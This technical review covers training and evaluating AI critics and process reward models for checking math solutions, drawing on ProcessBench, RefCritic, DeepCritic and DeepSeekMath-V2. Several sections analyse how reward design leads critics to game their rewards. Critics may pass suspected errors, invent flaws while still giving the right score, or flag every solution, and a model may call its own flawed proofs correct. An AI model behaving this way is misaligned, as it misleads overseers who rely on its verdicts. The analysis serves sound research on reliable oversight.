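| Share of solutions that are wrong | Wrong solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 900 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 95% |
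| One in twenty | 90 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 49% |

When most solutions are correct, even a small rate of false objections can produce as many flags as the real errors do. A critic's flags can therefore be less reliable on one set of solutions than on another, even if it is equally skilled on both. As solvers improve and make fewer errors, a critic has to raise fewer false objections to keep its flags equally reliable.

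ProcessBench is closer to the first row than the second. On Omni-MATH, where about three-quarters of the solutions are wrong, the results of Wu and colleagues imply that gpt-oss-120b flagged about 99% of the wrong solutions and 17% of the correct ones. If it kept those rates on a set where 5% of the solutions were wrong, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right.

Naagarajan and Streif found the same problem with a monitor for AI agents that falsely flagged 10% of successful runs. Only 25% of its flags would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace human review.

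### ProcessBench results, 2024 to 2026

When Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024, existing PRMs did badly on it. Five open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and others trained on rollouts, had average F1 scores of 26.6 to 42.1. The team's own PRM, trained on the human labels of PRM800K, scored 56.5. General language models prompted to act as critics often did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such models benefit from being able to reason about a solution before judging it.

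The comparison between QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-4o was uneven, however, because the open models' scores came from a majority vote over eight attempts, while GPT-4o and o1-mini had one attempt each. With a single attempt, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 49.1, well below GPT-4o.

Trained PRMs have since improved a lot. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) reached 67.5 with a 14-billion-parameter PRM, without human step labels or reference answers. They had a language model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reported 75.8 for a PRM of the same size. They also list GenPRM-7B, an earlier PRM half the size, at 74.3.

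| Model | Results published | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five open PRMs | December 2024 | 26.6 to 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | December 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (vote of eight) | December 2024 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | December 2024 | 87.9 |
| ScalePRM, 14B | December 2025 | 67.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-0528 (votes of eight) | December 2025 | About 86 each |
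| GPRM, 14B | November 2026 | 75.8 |

The figures of about 86 are Wu and colleagues' results converted to ProcessBench's F1. These three reasoning models are practically tied and slightly behind o1-mini, which still had the highest score in the November 2026 comparison. ProcessBench can still show whether one small PRM is better than another, but it no longer separates strong reasoning models.

Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark as saturated because most reasoning models can now tell whether a solution contains an error. They argue that its solutions came from older models without extended reasoning, which made more elementary mistakes than newer models. Models still have some room to improve at finding the exact step where a solution first goes wrong. It is unclear how much, because many of the labels on the hardest problems came from split votes among the experts, and a critic's choice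 of a different step may also be reasonable.

The two accuracies also help explain why newer models have not overtaken o1-mini. On OlympiadBench, gpt-oss-120b located about 81% of errors and o1-mini about 80%, but o1-mini accepted 95.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The newer model scored lower because it marked errors in more of the solutions that the experts had accepted, either because it was too strict or because it found flaws the experts had missed.

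### Scores for different types of error

ProcessBench does not record what kind of mistake a solution contains. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) sorted 6,216 test cases into nine categories, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions, circular reasoning and redundant steps. They made most of the cases by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

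A critic has to judge every step, and its score is based on F1 for individual steps. The best model in the original study scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for humans. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) later scored 74.6.

A single overall score would hide differences between the categories. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.6 on false statements made with great confidence but only 50.4 on redundant steps. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it overlooked mistakes, because a redundant step can be true, and training a PRM to recognize incorrect steps doesn't teach it to flag true ones.

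## Training critics to name the wrong step

The simplest way to train a PRM is as a classifier. The model reads a problem and its solution up to a given step, and outputs s, the probability that the step is correct. Training compares s with the step's label using a loss called binary cross-entropy:

loss = −log s if the step is correct, or −log(1 − s) if it is wrong

Suppose a classifier scores steps 0, 1 and 2 of the cosine solution at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. Step 2, the false identity, is the first error, so the losses are about 0.05, 0.11 and 1.20. Nearly all the loss comes from step 2, so training will mostly push down the scores of steps like it.

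The losses up to and including the first error add up to the negative log-probability that the classifier assigns to the labeled position. Gadetsky and colleagues can therefore describe standard PRM training as maximizing the probability of the labeled position, with one extra position for "no error".

Over many similar steps, the loss is lowest when s equals the share that are correct. A classifier therefore minimizes its loss by giving middling scores to steps it can't reliably classify, and the developer can decide later how low a score must be to count as an objection.

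The main drawbacks of classifiers are that they give no reasons and need many labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for comparison on all of PRM800K, which gave them about 712,000 step labels.

### Critics that reason before they judge

The same team's critic, ThinkPRM, writes out its reasoning about each step before labeling it. They started from open models that already produced long chains of reasoning. Simply asking these models to check solutions worked poorly. Changing a few words of the instructions could move the F1 score by three or four points. Some models tried to solve the problem from scratch, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of space without reaching a verdict.

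To get better examples, the team had QwQ-32B-Preview write many checks of solutions from PRM800K. The team kept a check only if every step had a readable verdict, all the verdicts matched the human labels, and the text was not too long. It stopped at 1,000 checks, which covered about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of PRM800K. It then trained models of several sizes to predict the text of these checks word by word, as in ordinary language-model training. Training the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, took 4.5 hours on one A100 chip.

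The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat a classifier built from the same base model on ProcessBench, although the classifier was trained on about 90 times as many labels. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning ability the base model already had, which meant the labels were needed only to select good examples of checking. They also tested ThinkPRM on physics and programming tasks.

In a second experiment, the team loosened the selection rule, keeping every check whose last verdict agreed with whether the final answer was right and ignoring the verdicts on earlier steps. This produced 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 under the strict rule, but the resulting critic was clearly worse at guiding a solver through MATH problems. Even the strict rule only compares labels, so it can still let through a check that correctly identifies the wrong step but gives a bad reason.

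Khalifa and colleagues also found that once ThinkPRM marked a step incorrect, it was more likely to reject the steps after it. This does little harm to finding the first error if the first rejection is right. ThinkPRM's scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves developers less room to adjust the threshold than they would have with a well-calibrated classifier.

### Training labels from repeated checks

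ThinkPRM still needs some human labels to select its examples. Rahman and colleagues replaced these labels with agreement among repeated checks in ScalePRM. They took 8,000 problems, had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each, and had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times. They then compared several ways of turning the checks into training data:

- An outcome vote takes the majority verdict on the whole solution and keeps one check that agrees with it.
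- A step vote takes the majority verdict on each step and keeps one check that agrees on all of them.
- In a meta-critique, the model criticizes its own first check and merges the two. The team also combined this with the outcome vote.

The comparison data came from a single check and from a check by a model that had seen the reference answer. The table gives the average ProcessBench F1 of PRMs trained on each kind of data, for a version that outputs only labels and a version that writes its reasons first.

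| Source of training data | Labels only | Reasons and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Single check with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Outcome vote | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome vote and meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step vote | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The step vote came first in both columns, although its lead over the other votes was small. Repeated checking without an answer key was at least as good as one check with the key. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because only the model without the key got 16 attempts.

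Rahman and colleagues also labeled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The step vote agreed with their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. If the checker's mistakes were independent and equally likely on every step, a vote of 16 checks would be right about 98% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect their own labeling errors, but much of it probably comes from mistakes that the checker repeats, which a vote cannot remove.

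Writing out reasons lowered the ProcessBench score in every row. This seems to conflict with ThinkPRM's results, but ThinkPRM started from models trained to reason at length, while ScalePRM's PRMs started from an ordinary instruction-following model. The PRM that wrote out reasons was still more useful for training a solver. A solver rewarded by it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% for one rewarded by the labels-only PRM.

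### Rewarding verdicts and useful critiques

All the methods so far train the critic to imitate labels or written checks. In reinforcement learning, the critic instead writes its own critiques and learns from their scores. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the critic writes a group of critiques for each solution, often eight, and a program scores them. Training then makes the critiques that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

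Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, turned to this method after imitation gave disappointing results. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 selected critiques raised its accuracy in judging solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when a solver used the critiques to revise its work, the solver's accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The team found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through faulty reasoning and that its advice was vague.

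RefCritic therefore uses two rewards:

total reward = verdict reward + λ × revision reward

The verdict reward is 1 if the critic correctly judges whether the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The revision reward applies only when the solution is wrong and the critic rejects it. The solver then writes eight revisions using the critique, and the revision reward is the share that reach the right answer. If three of the eight succeed and λ is 1, the total reward is 1 + 3/8 = 1.375.

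Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so the team trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps and then with λ = 1 for 300. The table shows how often the Qwen solver was right after one round of critique and revision. The third row is a control in which λ was 0 in both phases.

| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
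| Verdict reward in both phases | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Most of the gain came from the verdict reward, and the revision reward added one to two points. Good verdicts help even if the advice is poor, because the solver gets another attempt when it is wrong and keeps its answer when it is right. For a critic and solver built on a stronger reasoning model, the second phase raised the score on AIME 2025 but slightly lowered the scores on the other two tests.

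Tang and colleagues used no step labels, yet both critics became better at finding the first error. The Qwen critic averaged 68.0 on ProcessBench, up from 49.7 for the untrained model, and the critic built on the reasoning model averaged 77.1, up from 68.8. ThinkPRM scored 63.3 in the same test. Because RefCritic writes ordinary prose, a separate model had to extract the number of the rejected step from each critique, and this extractor may have caused some of the errors counted in these scores.

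### Learning to locate errors from verdicts alone

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that locates errors even more accurately, without a revision reward. The critic writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and then judges whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on this last judgment. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than every trained PRM in the comparison and slightly below o1-mini's 87.9.

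Checking the steps should help a critic judge the answer, so training on verdicts should also reinforce careful checking. Two controls support this. A version that gave labels without first reasoning gained 0.7 points in F1, compared with 13.9 for the same model with reasoning. Training the model to solve problems, rather than judge solutions, improved its score on one of two competitions but barely changed its ProcessBench score, so better problem-solving does not explain the result.

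The team also gives a mathematical argument. It shows that the critic's reasoning must contain at least this much information about which steps are correct:

(uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning) − (a term for wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the verdict once every step's label is known)

In mathematics the last term is usually small, because a solution's steps largely determine whether its answer is right. But the first term can't exceed one bit, the information in a yes-or-no verdict, and identifying one of eight equally likely steps takes three bits. A critic could therefore satisfy the bound by learning only that some step was wrong, without learning which one. The argument doesn't guarantee the improvement in localization, which is an experimental finding.

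During training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at judging whether an answer was wrong. But its score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model had found a shortcut for judging answers. They suggest stopping training when accuracy on these judgments levels off and the responses start getting shorter.

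Two annotators with doctoral-level training also read 60 critiques by a trained 4-billion-parameter model. The model named the right step in 47 of them and also explained the error correctly in 38 of those 47. In the other nine, a reward for naming the exact step would have gone to a critique with a faulty explanation.

### What an exact-step reward teaches

A developer with step labels can directly reward a critic for finding the first wrong step. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 4,500 long critiques, and then used reinforcement learning. A critique received a reward of 1 if it named the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, and 0 otherwise. The critic's average F1 on six test sets, four of them from ProcessBench, rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after imitation, and to 67.1 after reinforcement learning on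 40,700 solutions from PRM800K.

This reward matches the ProcessBench task exactly, but it can also teach a critic to pass solutions that it has reason to think are wrong. Let p be the critic's probability that a solution contains an error, and let q be the probability that its best guess of the step is right if there is one. The expected rewards are:

- flagging the best guess: p × q
- passing the solution: 1 − p

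Flagging pays more when pq > 1 − p, which rearranges to:

p > 1 / (1 + q)

If the critic always locates errors correctly (q = 1), it should flag a solution whenever the probability of an error is above 0.5. That threshold rises to 0.67 if the critic locates errors correctly half the time, and to 0.80 if it does so a quarter of the time.

Suppose a critic reads a long proof and estimates a 60% chance that it contains an error. If there is an error, the critic's best guess at the step has a 50% chance of being right. Flagging that step has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while passing the proof has an expected reward of 0.40, so the critic does better by passing a proof that is probably wrong. This effect is strongest where errors are hard to locate, which is often the case in long solutions to difficult problems.

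This can happen without the critic calculating p and q, because training favors whichever response gets more reward on average in cases that look alike to the critic.

GRPO could strengthen this tendency early in training. If a solution is wrong and none of the critiques in a group names the first wrong step, they all earn 0, and the critic learns nothing from that group. But if the solution is correct, the critiques that accept it earn 1 and those that flag an error earn 0. A critic that cannot yet locate errors would therefore learn mainly from correct solutions, where accepting the solution is what earns the reward.

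If a critic outputs only a step number, a reader also cannot tell whether it passed a solution because the solution looked sound or because it suspected an error but could not locate it. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for the verdict and the step separately.

### Changing the reward

Partial credit for detection lowers the threshold. Suppose a critic earns d when it flags a wrong solution but names the wrong step. Flagging then earns p × (q + d(1 − q)) on average, and the threshold becomes:

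p > 1 / (1 + q + d(1 − q))

With full credit (d = 1), the reward depends only on the verdict, not the location, so the threshold is 0.5 for any q.

A penalty of c for each false objection raises the threshold to (1 + c) / (1 + c + q). A penalty of m for each missed error lowers it to 1 / (1 + q + m). *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains critics of computer code, tests a penalty for missed errors by subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the critic accepts a faulty program.

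| Reward | Threshold if q = 1 | Threshold if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step only | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Half credit for detection | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Full credit for detection | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact step, penalty of 0.5 for a false objection | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Exact step, penalty of 0.5 for a missed error | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A penalty for false objections makes the critic object less often in every case, but the threshold for objecting is still highest where the critic has trouble locating errors. Partial credit doesn't change this threshold when the critic is sure of the location, but it reduces what the critic gains by finding the exact step, from 1 to 1 − d.

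RefCritic's revision reward also shifts the threshold for flagging a solution. If a share r of the revisions succeed, correctly flagging a wrong solution earns 1 + λr on average, while correctly passing a correct one earns 1. The critic should flag a solution when its probability of being wrong, p, exceeds 1 / (2 + λr). With λ = 1 and r = 3/8, the threshold is 0.42, so the reward encourages the critic to flag some solutions that are probably correct.

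*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses partial credit to train critics of AI agents. The critic's overall verdict counts for 30% of the reward and its step labels for 70%. For a failed run, the label score is the product of two numbers, one for leaving correct steps alone and one for catching incorrect ones, so a critic that gives every step the same label gets no credit for its labels. The researchers added the credit for the verdict because otherwise a critic that catches no mistakes at first would have nothing to learn from on failed runs.

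A developer can also make a critic stricter after training. Kong and colleagues, who trained their critic with a reward that also checks its analysis, run it eight times on each proof and accept the proof only if all eight runs accept it. This catches errors that a single run often misses, but it also rejects more valid proofs. If each run independently rejected 5% of valid proofs, the eight runs together would reject 34% of them.

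### The share of correct solutions in training

The reward sets the threshold, but the training data influence p. Suppose a critic notices a type of line that appears three times as often in wrong solutions as in correct ones. The probability of an error given this line is 0.43 if 20% of the training solutions are wrong, 0.75 if half are wrong, and 0.92 if 80% are wrong. With an exact-step reward and q = 0.5, the critic should pass the solution in the first case and flag it in the other two.

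If most training solutions are wrong, a critic rewarded only for its verdict can score well by calling every solution wrong without reading it. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes a critic trained on about 75% wrong solutions that soon began to call nearly every solution wrong. Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions fixed this. Tang and colleagues avoided the bias by keeping at most one correct and one wrong solution to each problem.

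*Beyond the Verdict* found a similar pattern in code, where 85% of the training programs were faulty. The critic's reward rose during training, but its accuracy on separate validation data stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of times it used a tool to examine a program also fell, from 4.9 to less than one.

Rewarding a critic only for naming the exact step gives some protection against critics that flag every solution. If 75% of solutions are wrong and the reward depends only on the verdict, a critic that learns nothing from reading them does best by flagging them all. Under an exact-step reward, flagging everything earns more than accepting everything only if the critic can guess the first wrong step in more than a third of the wrong solutions.

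### How well experiments support the derivation

These experiments support the part of the derivation about the training mix. The evidence about the exact-step reward is less direct. If that reward strongly favored calling solutions correct, DeepCritic should have flagged fewer of them during reinforcement learning, but it flagged more on the harder datasets.

| Dataset | First error located, before and after | Correct solutions passed, before and after |
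|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.5% → 60.9% | 92.7% → 94.3% |
| MATH | 47.0% → 64.3% | 87.7% → 84.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.8% → 52.3% | 76.7% → 72.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 30.2% → 48.0% | 75.1% → 71.0% |

The critic located many more errors on all four datasets, and on the three harder ones it also accepted slightly fewer correct solutions. This is consistent with the derivation, because training can change both p and q. As the critic gets better at locating errors, q rises and the threshold falls. The training solutions also came from PRM800K, in which wrong solutions far outnumber correct ones, and this would raise p.

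Rewarding correct verdicts can also make a critic that rarely objects do so more often. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to solve problems and criticize its own steps. After imitation alone, the model accepted 98.8% of its correct answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. After reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts, it accepted 89.8% of its correct answers and caught 42.6% of its wrong ones. When reinforcement learning rewarded only solving and format, the model caught 21.2% of its wrong answers, so about two-thirds of the improvement in catching errors depended on the verdict reward.

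The prediction that an exact-step reward makes critics pass solutions they suspect are wrong has been derived but not tested. A test would require training the same model twice on the same solutions, once with the exact-step reward and once with the verdict reward, and comparing how often each version passes wrong solutions whose errors are hard to locate. Yang, Chen and colleagues used only the exact-step reward, while Fan and colleagues used only the verdict reward. Their models and training data also differ, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

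## Rewarding an objection only if it is valid

A critic can reach the right verdict on a solution for the wrong reason. On the olympiad proofs in *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict 88.3% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 72.3% when it also had to name the first wrong step. A reward based only on verdicts would have given it full credit for the roughly one proof in six where its verdict was right but it failed this stricter test.

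In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) described a similar gap in training a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and then score it. The verifier could invent a flaw in a flawed proof and still earn the full reward if it gave the right score. To close the gap, they trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the flaws the verifier reports exist and justify its score.

### The right score for an invented reason

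The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had one of its models write the proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of them on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution. It describes any issues and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, then:

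score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 therefore earns 0.5. A format reward, which is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise, multiplies this amount. Neither term depends on whether the issues the verifier reports are real.

Suppose a proof that √2 + √3 is irrational has three steps: √2 and √3 are both irrational, the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational, and therefore √2 + √3 is irrational. The conclusion is true, but the claim about sums is false, since √2 + (−√2) = 0. The proof depends on that claim, so its true score is 0. The table shows what four analyses of this proof would earn with and without a check on the reason each one gives.

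| Verifier's analysis | Score given | Reward without the check | Meta-verification score | Reward with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of two irrational numbers can be rational | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The proof replaces √2 + √3 with √5 (it does not) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the check, the invented objection about √5 earns the same reward as the real one. A verifier trained this way could learn to recognize weak proofs by their style and then make up a reason.

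### How the meta-verifier works

To build the meta-verifier, the team had experts grade a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a model to predict the grades. An analysis gets 0 if none of the defects it reports is valid and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are valid, or if it reports none, it gets 1, reduced to 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the score does not match the defects. The verifier's full reward is then a product:

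reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verification score

The meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. It therefore penalizes false objections but not missed errors, which the score reward penalizes instead.

After training with the full reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and its ratings were also part of the verifier's training reward, so some of the gain could come from objections that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. The verifier could also have raised its average by reporting fewer issues, although that would probably have made its scores less accurate. A new round of expert grading would help separate these explanations.

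Multiplying the terms also affects when the critic gets more reward for objecting than for passing a proof. For proofs that are either correct or fatally flawed, the incentive is the same as with an exact-step reward, except that it depends on the critic's chance of stating a valid objection instead of its chance of finding the step. The critic can again expect more reward for passing a proof it thinks is probably wrong. The unchanged accuracy of DeepSeek's verifier does not rule this out, because the verifier could have become worse on flawed proofs and better on sound ones.

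Shao and colleagues applied the same check to a model's criticism of its own work. When the model had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof's score and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it describes the flaws accurately and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

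The final model, using many rounds of checking and revision, fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. This suggests that the verifier was a useful training signal, but it doesn't show how much of the verifier's value came from the meta-verifier.

### Labeling new proofs automatically

As the model's proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took annotators longer to find. The team first gave the annotators several of the verifier's analyses to work from, and later automated the labeling:

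1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports an issue several times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these assessments confirm its findings.
3. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, the proof gets 1. The team discards all other proofs or sends them to experts.

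Suppose three of eight analyses give a proof a score of 0, and the rule requires two of them to be valid. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three, the label is 0. If it confirms only one, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped from the data.

This process replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but give no figure.

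The process protects better against invented issues than against missed ones. An invented issue counts only if a majority of the assessments confirm it. But if no analysis mentions a real flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to pass similar proofs.

Running more checks helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by letting the reliability of a check vary from case to case. Suppose a check catches half of all errors. If every error has the same 50% chance of being caught and the checks are independent, only 0.4% of errors will get past all eight of eight checks. But if the chance is spread evenly from 0% for some errors to 100% for others, about 11% of errors will get past all eight.

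### Comparing the critic's reasons with an expert's

Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier an easier task. For each proof, it receives an expert's account of the errors and checks only whether the critic's analysis agrees with that account. It is told not to grade the proof again. In this role, the open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with human experts on 96.7% of the analyses. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no expert account to compare with, so it may be less reliable.

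An objection matches the expert's account only if it names the same step and gives essentially the same reason. The reward has four levels:

| Critic's analysis | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict, with every relevant error found and no significant false objections | 1 |
| Right verdict and the first fatal error found, but some minor errors missed or a few minor false objections | 0.75 |
| Right verdict, but the fatal error missed or the reasons badly wrong | 0.5 |
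| Wrong verdict | 0 |

A critic that invents a flaw in a wrong proof can therefore earn half the reward, whereas under DeepSeek's rule it earns nothing. But the half credit also makes the critic less inclined to approve proofs it suspects are wrong, just as partial credit for detection does.

The team trained its verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. The experts annotated proofs on which a model's repeated checks had disagreed, and many of these proofs contained errors. A verifier trained on them alone could learn to reject proofs by default. The team therefore had the models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them using the experts' suggested corrections, then checked the results with strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5. This added about 1,200 correct proofs.

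Repaired proofs should be useful examples because they can share much of their text with the flawed originals. A critic that judged proofs by topic or style would have trouble telling the two apart. But models checked the repairs, so any flaw they missed would enter the training data in a proof treated as correct.

Kong and colleagues tested each addition to their method on 94 proofs kept out of training. The scores in the table depend only on the verdicts.

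| Verifier | Correct proofs passed | Wrong proofs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained with the four-level reward instead | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| Extra expert annotations added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight checks that must all accept the proof | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
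| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Rewarding the explanation raised F1 by 2.6 points. If about half of the 94 proofs were wrong, the verifier flagged only two or three more wrong proofs than before. Adding repaired proofs raised F1 by much more, 12.7 points. The extra annotations, which came mostly from wrong proofs, had made the verifier so strict that it rejected 43% of the correct ones. The repaired proofs cut that to 19%, though the verifier then missed slightly more errors.

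The four-level reward was mainly meant to improve the explanations, but the comparison does not show whether it did, because a correct verdict counts even if its explanation is wrong. The trained verifier also receives a reference solution, which may have helped it beat GPT-5.5.

### Naming the step or explaining the error

Rewarding a critic for naming the exact step also checks its reason for objecting, since a critic that invents a flaw will usually put it in the wrong place. Computing the reward takes very little compute, because a program only has to compare two numbers.

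*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewarding critics of images for locating a fault with rewarding them for explaining it. For location, the critic drew a box around the faulty region, and a program measured how well the box overlapped with the correct one. For explanation, the critic described the fault, and a language model compared the description with a reference. The two rewards worked about equally well. On a separate test, one model scored 0.661 after training with boxes and 0.662 with explanations, and another scored 0.671 and 0.670. The program took about 0.02 milliseconds to compute each reward, while the language model took about 20. But neither reward raised the scores by more than 0.017, so a difference between the two would have been hard to detect.

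The team also found that training verdicts and locations as separate tasks worked better than combining them in one reward. In a combined reward, a critic with the wrong verdict gets no credit for its reasons, so it learns little about locating errors until its verdicts are mostly right. DeepSeek's reward, which is a product, has a similar property, because the verifier gets nothing if it gives a fatally flawed proof a score of 1.

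A critic can name the right step for the wrong reason. In the cosine solution, it might correctly name step 2 as the first error but claim that the step fails because cosine is not symmetric about 180°. Cosine does have that symmetry, so the objection is invalid. A reward based only on naming the exact step would still give this critique full credit. Fan and colleagues' annotators found real critiques with the same kind of fault.

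Checking a critic's reason can also be more lenient than rewarding only the exact step. If a critic reports only the second of two independent fatal errors, DeepSeek's meta-verifier should accept the objection, because the defect exists and justifies the score, but the critic would earn nothing under an exact-step reward. Kong and colleagues' reward falls between the two because it gives the critic half credit for the verdict.

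Training that ignores a critic's reasons can make those reasons worse. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics that choose the better of two answers to a request and explain the choice. Another model compared each explanation with a reference explanation. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter critic on one of their three tests.

| Training | Right choices | Right choices with a mismatched reason |
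|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Reward for the choice | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Reward only if the choice and the reason are both right | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Rewarding only the choice made the critic slightly more accurate but its reasons less reliable. The share of mismatched reasons also rose on the other two tests. For a smaller critic, the share rose on those two tests but fell slightly on the one in the table. A reason that differs from the reference is not always bad, because there can be several good reasons to prefer an answer.

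Ignoring a critic's reasons may do less harm in mathematics than in judging the general quality of an answer, because a mathematical verdict depends more directly on whether the steps are correct. The critics that Fan and colleagues trained became much better at locating errors when the reward depended only on the verdict.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare judgments that reach the same correct verdict and train the critic to prefer those with better justifications, without using a reference explanation. Because the verdicts match, they can reward better reasons without giving the critic an incentive to change its verdict.

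### Shared blind spots

A meta-verifier can fail if it makes the same mistakes as the critic. If both accept the false claim that the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational, the critic will miss the error in the earlier example, and the meta-verifier may reject another critic's valid objection to it. The risk is greatest when the two are closely related, as when Shao and colleagues trained a single model to do both jobs.

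Using a different model may not remove the problem. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random choices among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were also more alike.

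Models are particularly bad at checking their own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. This is partly encouraging for meta-verification, because the models could recognize the errors and a meta-verifier reads the critic's analysis as outside text.

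Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported issue is easier than finding one, but they give no measurements. Checking may be easier because a good objection can contain its own evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", such as a counterexample, that lets a verifier check the claim. In the irrationality proof, √2 + (−√2) = 0 is a witness that anyone can check quickly. Other objections are harder to check. To confirm that a long proof never shows that a shortest curve exists, a meta-verifier has to search the whole proof.

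In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on people. Their 32 participants answered 66.3% of school mathematics questions correctly when working alone, 82.5% when they compared two other people's solutions, and 90.6% when they also had two critiques of those solutions. Each stage took about 15 minutes per question.

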